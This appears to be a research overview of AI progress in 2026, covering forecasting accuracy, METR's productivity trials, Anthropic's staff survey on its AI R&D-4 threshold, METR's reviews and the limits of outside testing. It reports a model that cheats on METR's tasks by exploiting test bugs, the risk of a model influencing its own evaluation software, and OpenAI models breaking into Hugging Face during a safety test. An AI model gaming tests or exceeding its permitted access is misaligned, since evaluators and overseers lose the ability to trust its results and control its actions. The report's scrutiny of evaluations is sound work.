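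Ho gave AI a 10% chance of building the website acceptably by the end of 2026, with 5% for the article and 10% for the copying. Ho expected the chance to reach 50% in late 2027 for the website, mid-2028 for the copying and around the start of 2029 for the article. Ho found writing the article easier than building the website would be, but expected AI to take longer to master it because companies can't easily measure good writing and train models to produce it.

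The website forecast relied partly on METR's trend. Ho expected a time horizon of about one day by December and thought the job would take a person several days. METR published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 two weeks later, so Ho's 10% forecast was probably too low, for the same reason that Cotra's was. The other two forecasts depended less on that trend, and for the article Ho had no clear trend to extrapolate.

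Greenblatt got months of work out of models from the same period, while Ho could not get a usable article. Greenblatt had built software to manage the agents and mostly chose tasks where the agents could check their own work. Ho deliberately used ordinary products and put in about as much effort as on a normal working day. Ho's test is therefore a good guide to what a busy person would have got from a model that month, but a poor guide to the most the model could do. Ho also warned against reading the test as a forecast of unemployment, because people whose tasks AI takes over can move to work that AI still does badly.

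### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Todd, a writer on AI, had also made forecasts for LEAP, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events) and the public. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

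| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd, well above all three groups' averages) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

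Todd blames the low forecasts on two mistakes. One was aiming halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, much as Cotra did in January. The other was misjudging how benchmark scores grow. At low scores, steady progress tends to multiply a score, so a model family that has gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to go from 10% to 20% than from 10% to 12%.

AI progressed faster in mathematics than most researchers expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. In January, Cotra had predicted that by the end of 2026 AI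 probably still couldn't, among other things, write a paper from scratch that was fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal.

Todd's ranking of the groups is less certain than the finding that most people underestimated the pace of AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 forecasts from 2022, on AI and other risks, and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate. Superforecasters underestimated progress the least on one question, which was when AI would beat top human forecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that they expected this by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters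 on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems had drawn level by July 2026.

Some forecasts for 2025 were also quite accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a different survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by 20 percentage points.

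Todd thinks company leaders forecast progress well, although what they expected in six months took six to 18. Seeing unreleased models should help them, but they also benefit when investors believe their forecasts. In 2026, even independent forecasters who already expected very rapid progress had to move their dates earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their estimate for automated coding more than a year earlier, partly because of Opus 4.6. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the latest AI-driven acceleration "very unexpected".

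Forecasts of AI performance on real work may instead have been too high. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on research tasks inside the two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the scenario *AI 2027*, which Todd rates among the most accurate forecasts, were more than 110 times each company's figure.

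Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of task, but Greenblatt had tried to allow for this. In early 2026 he thought that horizons on AI companies' internal tasks were only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. If Naam's comparison is even roughly right, his allowance was far too small.

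## Productivity experiments that became hard to run

METR had already tried to measure AI's effect on real work directly, rather than through time horizons. Between February and June 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They worked on popular projects that were, on average, ten years old with over a million lines of code. The average developer had five years' experience on their project. METR paid them $150 an hour.

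### The 2025 trial

Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each job. If so, they could use any tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers finished each job by submitting a pull request, a proposed code change that another developer usually reviews before it goes in, and reported how long they had worked.

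*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial covering 246 tasks of about two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside specialists in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

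Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better, where they needed less help.

Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that more reliable models could speed up these same developers. The 19% figure therefore describes early-2025 tools in a setting that was hard for those tools. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant could accept having been slower with AI at the time, but found that much harder to believe of the models released over the following months.

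The developers' misjudgment of AI's effect may matter more than the slowdown itself. Their predictions of how long each job would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell long jobs from short ones. But they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. One reason may be that people do each job only once, so they never see how long it would have taken the other way. Some developers also found working with AI less tiring, which could make the time seem shorter.

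Anyone who judges AI from personal use has the same problem, including employees whom AI companies survey about their own productivity. If the error is about 40 percentage points, someone who reports saving a fifth of their time may be losing time. In May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had compared people's beliefs with experimental results for the same people on the same measure, so it is unclear whether the error has since shrunk or changed direction.

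### The second experiment

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks. The design was much the same, but METR cut the pay to $50 an hour. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues) described the results as an unreliable signal.

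With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it bases this largely on conversations with participants and calls its own data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

The experiments became hard to run mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, and the lower pay probably contributed. According to METR (2026), between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 without it. The participant quoted above had also kept important or daunting tasks out of the first trial, so this problem affected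 the 19% figure too, though nobody knows by how much.

Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six of them take 105 minutes because it gets in the way slightly, and the other four take 25 minutes because it does most of the work. The ten jobs take 730 minutes with AI instead of 1,000, a saving of 27%.

If the developer withholds the four jobs on which AI helps most, the remaining six take 600 minutes without AI and 630 with it, so the experiment shows a 5% slowdown. Withholding only two of the four gives totals of 800 and 680 minutes, a saving of 15%. The coin flip can't correct this bias, because it balances only the jobs that developers submit. Recruiting a hundred more developers who behave the same way would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

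Losing developers altogether has a similar effect. If AI halves the time a colleague needs for ten such jobs, the true time saving for the two people combined is 38.5%, but the colleague is the more likely of the two to refuse to take part.

METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI. That conclusion holds only if developers can tell which jobs AI helps with most, and in 2025 they misjudged its average effect. But AI cutting a job from 20 hours to two is much easier to notice than the difference between 100 minutes and 119.

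Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish a job if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the jobs assigned that way. If the abandoned jobs were the slowest, the average time without AI came out too low, which again made AI look less useful. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long each job had taken.

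### What METR tried instead

Any figure for AI's effect on productivity depends on which tasks it covers, because people change what they do once some tasks take less time. METR (2026) distinguishes the time AI saves on the tasks people did before they had it, the time it saves on the tasks they choose now, and the increase in the value of their work. The increase in value should lie between the other two, provided people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task.

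In one of METR's examples, a document takes one hour to write, and a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. An engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between the two completes four documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and four of each with AI. With AI, the old day's work would take 4.8 hours, so the engineer is 67% more productive on the old tasks. Without AI, the new day's work would take 24 hours, so the gain on the new tasks is 200%. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises by 124%. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick, which can produce huge time savings but add little value.

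This distinction helps in reading Amy Deng's analysis for METR (2026). To avoid requiring anyone to give up AI, Deng collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven METR technical staff in January 2026. One AI model summarised the transcripts, and another then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to produce the parts that succeeded. Deng divided that estimate by the time each person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. Each person's ratio fell between about 1.5 and 13.

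Deng treats these ratios as soft upper bounds on how much more productive AI made each person. They cover only tasks that people chose to do with AI, including Cadillac tasks. In a sample of eight pull requests by one staff member, tasks that this person would otherwise have skipped made up about 47% of the estimated time. In the 34 cases Deng checked, the AI judge's time estimates were also usually longer than people's, typically by no more than a factor of two or three. Staff also don't write code all day, and someone who works four times faster for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is 2.5 times as productive overall.

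An upper bound of 1.5 means that AI probably raised that person's productivity by half at most, while an upper bound of 13 rules out very little. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one, so some of the difference may come from extra, lower-value tasks. Epoch AI also used AI judges to estimate the effort behind engineers' work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and describes the result as an upper bound on time saved.

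METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how AI changed the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. This fits the argument about changing tasks, but all the answers are respondents' beliefs, so they can't set a firm upper or lower limit on the actual effect. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

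METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR examined the seven respondents who claimed the largest gains. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value. The median respondent also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's trial was measuring a slowdown at that time, though among different people doing different work.

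The newest substitute for these experiments is to give every participant the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

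Participants could not withhold from the experiment the jobs on which AI helps most, and none of them had to work without AI. But the experiment measures only how much better one model is than another on a single job. The newer model could do better than the older one even if both slowed people down compared with working without AI.

### Trials that finish after the next models arrive

Biology trials are slow for other reasons. They don't have the same problem with volunteers, because novices aren't being asked to give up an established way of working with AI. In summer 2025, METR researcher Luca Righetti helped a group called Active Site test whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. Earlier that year, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models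 or only the internet while they spent eight weeks attempting basic laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus.

About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, against about 7% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

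Righetti wrote in lessons for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A team of four had worked on the trial for more than a year, whereas companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Social scientists face the same difficulty. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that a randomised trial can take two years or longer, by which time the AI model it tested may no longer be available.

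Righetti thinks money is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such trials. This one cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, and adding another model to a trial costs little once participants have been recruited. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use on each model between trials. If horizons on software tasks keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will roughly triple from one trial to the next. AI progress in biology may happen at a different pace, but the newest models will probably still be well ahead of those in the latest trial.

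The proposal also depends on companies being able to strengthen a model's safeguards after its release, which they can't do once people have downloaded the weights. A negative result may partly reflect inexperienced users. In the biology trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the AI identify what had gone wrong.

### Code written and software released

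Other researchers have studied records of ordinary work, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI. These studies are much larger than METR's trials, but without random assignment it is harder to tell what AI caused.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company nearly reached it in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with use. After strict adjustment for company-wide changes, the estimated increase was about 1.5-fold, though the study could not determine its exact size because developers chose when and how much to use AI. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

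The company paid for AI tools without usage limits, so most other companies would probably gain less. It gained hardly anything in older parts of its code, which fits the 2025 trial's result on large, mature projects. Reviewers each handled about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there is no clear sign yet that quality fell.

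A pull request is still only a step towards a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for people who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone.

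| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. If the elasticity were zero, extra code would be useless without a matching amount of human work, and the higher it is, the more easily one can replace the other. At 0.25, even unlimited code would increase releases only up to a limit.

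Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck across 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions. This is consistent with another result in METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a common coding benchmark.

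Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them; the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, such as the code AI developers use to train and test new models.

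## Anthropic's staff survey and METR's review of it

AI companies can watch their models do this internal work, and in February 2026 Anthropic relied on its employees' opinions of that work when deciding how to classify Claude Opus 4.6. The company's safety policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses once it can fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Such a model might speed up AI development so much that the company's ways of assessing and reducing risk no longer worked.

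### Tests that Opus 4.6 had outgrown

Anthropic's evaluators had built a set of AI research tasks to show that a model fell short of AI R&D-4. They reasoned that a model that failed most of the tasks could not do the job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the results for Opus 4.6, and the table shows four of them.

| Task | Needed to pass | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level machine-learning code | 100-fold | 190-fold at best, or 427-fold with an experimental scaffold |
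| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold |
| Complete a set of small research projects | Score of 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests | 66% of complex tests |

Passing these tests doesn't show that a model can replace a researcher. Where Anthropic estimated how long a skilled person would need to meet the standard, the estimate was usually between 4 and 40 hours. Each task also has a clear goal, while a junior researcher may spend weeks on a project whose goal is vague. A failure would have shown that the model was below the threshold, but the previous model, Opus 4.5, had already passed the research projects test with a score of 0.604.

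The 427-fold speed-up was a further problem. Anthropic thought an expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold, and the model reached 427-fold when given a different scaffold. This showed that the company's standard set-up had missed some of what the model could do, and nobody knew how much more a better set-up would reveal.

Anthropic's staff were short of time, so they also used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to test it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own test results this way, but considered the risk small for Opus 4.6.

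### What Anthropic asked its staff

With most of the tests saturated, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether improvements to scaffolding and tools had a more than 50% chance of making Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this one included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic acknowledged that people who use a model less know less about its abilities.

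Eleven people said such a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Some of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

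Respondents said the model lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. But several thought it had enough raw ability for the job, and with some help it had sometimes finished a junior researcher's week-long task in under a day. The median respondent thought it made them twice as productive. Anthropic also looked at records of internal use and found many real research tasks that the model had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

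Anthropic argued that measuring a model's effect on real research might be cheaper than building another fixed set of tasks, and eventually more accurate. It described its case as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models would probably cross the threshold soon. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down.

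A wrong answer would have had limited practical consequences that month. For a model over the threshold, Anthropic's policy required a security standard that Opus 4.6 already met and a written case that the company had identified and reduced the most pressing risks from misaligned models. Anthropic had promised to publish a report making that case for every frontier model stronger than Opus 4.5, to avoid depending on subjective judgements like this one. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10.

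### How much sixteen answers can establish

By the usual 5% statistical standard, getting no yes answers from 16 people rules out only the possibility that more than about 17% of Anthropic's technical staff would have answered yes. If the share were 17%, the chance that 16 randomly chosen people would all answer no would be 0.83 to the power of 16, or about 5%. If it were 10%, a sample of 16 would still contain no yes answers almost one time in five. Even if everyone answered no, Anthropic would have needed 59 answers to lower the limit to 5% of staff and 299 to lower it to 1%.

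These figures assume that the sixteen people were a random sample and answered independently. Suppose instead that they came from four teams of four, and teammates always agreed because they used the same tools and had discussed the model together. Anthropic would then have had only four independent opinions. Even if 53% of teams would have said yes, all four would say no about one time in twenty. If teammates agreed often but not always, the limit would be somewhere between 17% and 53%.

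Surveying more employees wouldn't correct errors they all share. If they know a model mainly through the company's current tools, they may all underestimate what it could do with better tools, which is what Anthropic asked them to judge.

Five of the 16 respondents (31%) answered yes, which in a random sample would be compatible with anything from 11% to 59% of staff. Anthropic then followed up with only those five, whose answers implied a higher risk, so the count could only fall. It had good reason to question answers that seemed inconsistent, but some of the eleven who said no may also have misunderstood the threshold.

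All of these percentages are the share of employees who would say yes, not the probability that the model can do the job. If every employee had put that probability at 40%, all of them would have answered no.

### METR's objections

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February used the survey to support the broader conclusion that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. METR classed most of its main objections as significant and the rest as minor. Significant objections cast real doubt on a claim without overturning the conclusion.

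One of METR's significant objections was that the answer options were too coarse. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. It reasonably treated the small sample as a minor issue, since collecting more answers on the same form would not have made them less coarse.

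METR also doubted that people can answer such questions accurately, since the developers in its 2025 trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, their "no" answers would be more convincing, because even people who overrated the model didn't think it could do the job. But the survey also asked how much better the model could become with three months of work on its tools, and the trial doesn't show whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate that. METR was especially sceptical of such judgements from people who had spent little time with the model.

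METR's third significant objection was that AI research could speed up dramatically before AI replaced anyone completely. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research, no model would have crossed AI R&D-4, but the speed-up could bring many of the same dangers as crossing it. The survey didn't rule this out, and its median respondent already reported a doubling in productivity, although that figure is as uncertain as any other self-estimate.

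In the risk report, Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that AI would automate it before, for example, dangerous biology. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it, ideally by comparing models with human experts in several fields.

METR considered the survey's wording a minor issue. The title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", named the stricter safety level at stake, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would be a main input in ruling it in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees could easily tell which answer the company expected. METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure in a follow-up conversation than on a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had read only summaries of the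 conversations.

These summaries also showed that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question again. Anthropic said that this person had clearly been answering something different, but the accurate result was fifteen noes and one missing answer. METR classed the miscount as significant in its original review, then dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. The correction has little statistical effect, raising the 17% limit to about 18%.

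METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported that conclusion, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating an important field of research. In February, Anthropic could not have used the evidence from public use, because it did not exist until after the release. Such evidence would never exist for a model that the company used only internally.

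METR's own tests were also becoming less useful for this purpose. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on its capabilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, so it too had to rely on the company it was checking.

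### The August report

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the company's threshold for automated AI research. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) said Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. The report also covered an internal system called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than the company's best public model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

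This time Anthropic directly addressed how much AI was speeding up its research, the question that METR had said the February report neglected. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version of the report said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Such an estimate is far too imprecise for a gap of 0.03 to show whether the true figure is above or below two.

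METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR had accepted Anthropic's view that Opus 4.6, an earlier model, fell short of full automation, and had objected mainly to the evidence for it.

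The terms of review had also changed. In May Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. It still had that power in October, when METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered to its findings. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the November review.

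### OpenAI's precautionary classification

OpenAI had a similar problem judging a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks in the same week that Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Its safety policy rates a model's cybersecurity ability "High" if the model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. A model could do this by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company was not certain the new coding model could do either. OpenAI applied the safeguards for High models anyway because it could not rule out the ability.

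OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills, so it chose a test for each skill. Professional hacking puzzles test whether a model can find advanced flaws, a simulated network tests whether it can carry out a whole attack, and a set of vulnerable web applications tests whether it works consistently. A model has to pass all three tests to count as High, but passing them doesn't prove that it is High. The simulated network, for example, has no defenders trying to stop the attack.

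GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. On the web applications it scored 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent for a High rating. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the difference is about three attempts, which could easily be chance. *Model Evaluation*, a report by the outside security company Irregular, found that the model was strong on individual tasks but completed none of Irregular's full attack scenarios. Irregular called the High rating a conservative choice. The safeguards included automated monitoring and restricted access to the model's advanced abilities, according to Fortune (2026).

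OpenAI and Anthropic both had tests that could rule out a dangerous ability but not confirm it. When GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's tests, the company treated the ability as present. When Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's tests, the company looked for other evidence that the ability was absent, although it also wrote the report its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's approach doesn't depend on a staff survey, but it can restrict legitimate users of a model that may not be dangerous.

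The two decisions concerned different risks, so comparing them reveals little about which company is more cautious overall. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach High on AI self-improvement, the category closest to Anthropic's AI R&D-4. Anthropic added safeguards against cyber misuse to Opus 4.6 after the model saturated the company's cybersecurity tests, even though Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for that risk.

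OpenAI could act on its doubts because it already had safeguards for High models. Anthropic's next threshold, AI R&D-5, covers models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In February Anthropic expected to need much stronger safeguards for those models, but had not yet worked them out in enough detail to commit to them.

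## Outside testers with little time and voluntary access

Outside testers could check company decisions like these, but by summer 2026 many had too little time with the models. Some testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that they now got days with a new model before its release instead of weeks. Companies often gave several testers one shared connection to the model and capped the number of requests, so large tests soon hit the limit. If four testers equally shared a cap of 100 runs a day, each would need 40 days to complete the roughly 1,000 runs in METR's usual measurement.

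Tests were also using more computing power. Researchers told The Information that current models can work on a single task for hours or days, so measuring their performance can take that long too.

Someone asked Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal told Axios that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A benchmark with 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million, and each flaw would stop being useful once the software's maker fixed it.

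One AI company told Canal that its model could simply look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save money, but it would involve testing the model's hacking ability on other people's systems. The week before the Axios report, OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test.

Most of the complaints about time came from unnamed testers, who naturally want more. METR publishes the terms of its own evaluations, which can be used to partly check these complaints.

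### Three evaluations and their terms

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards. METR used both through an API, which lets software send requests to a model. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also updated its answers to an earlier questionnaire about risk.

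Sol cheated on METR's usual software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but little data remained for the longest tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours (nearly six years of full-time work).

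Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Taken literally, the 11.3-hour figure would put Sol slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals more than 16 months of progress at METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

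METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on OpenAI, which supplied those scores for its own model.

METR depended on the developer even more when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) drew mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks AI's effect on research. It supplemented these with its own tests. Three weeks later, METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, in which it examined whether the model would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

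| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 26 | September 1 | September 22 |
| Time with the model | Not published | 10 business days | 10 business days |
| Access | API, two versions, raw reasoning | API, visible reasoning | API |
| METR's own tests | Its usual software tasks | A small number of tasks | Five tasks |
| Company's power over the text | OpenAI had to approve it | Anthropic could edit it, METR signed off | Anthropic could edit it, METR signed off |
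| Stated limits | No robust time horizon, not formal oversight | Preliminary | Preliminary, no check of policy thresholds or alignment |

Ten business days is better than the "days" that testers described in July, but it is about the minimum METR needs for its usual measurement, even on a public model. Even several months of access would not have helped much without harder tasks, though. In June, METR could not establish an upper bound for Mythos 5, which solved some tasks that no public model had solved before.

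METR saw weaknesses in Mythos 5 that a simple score would not have shown. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. To find such weaknesses, a person has to read the model's work closely, which is hard to do for many tasks in two weeks.

Companies sometimes give testers access earlier. METR recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, almost seven weeks before it published them. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one task about training a small model quickly and on what Anthropic told it. By publication, METR had completed a fuller assessment inside the company and referred readers to that instead.

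A company can also make a limited test sound more conclusive than it was. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic said that the model was far from replacing its researchers, that it had measured no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR had said that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, but someone who reads only Anthropic's could easily think the external testing had confirmed its conclusions.

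### When the model may recognise the test

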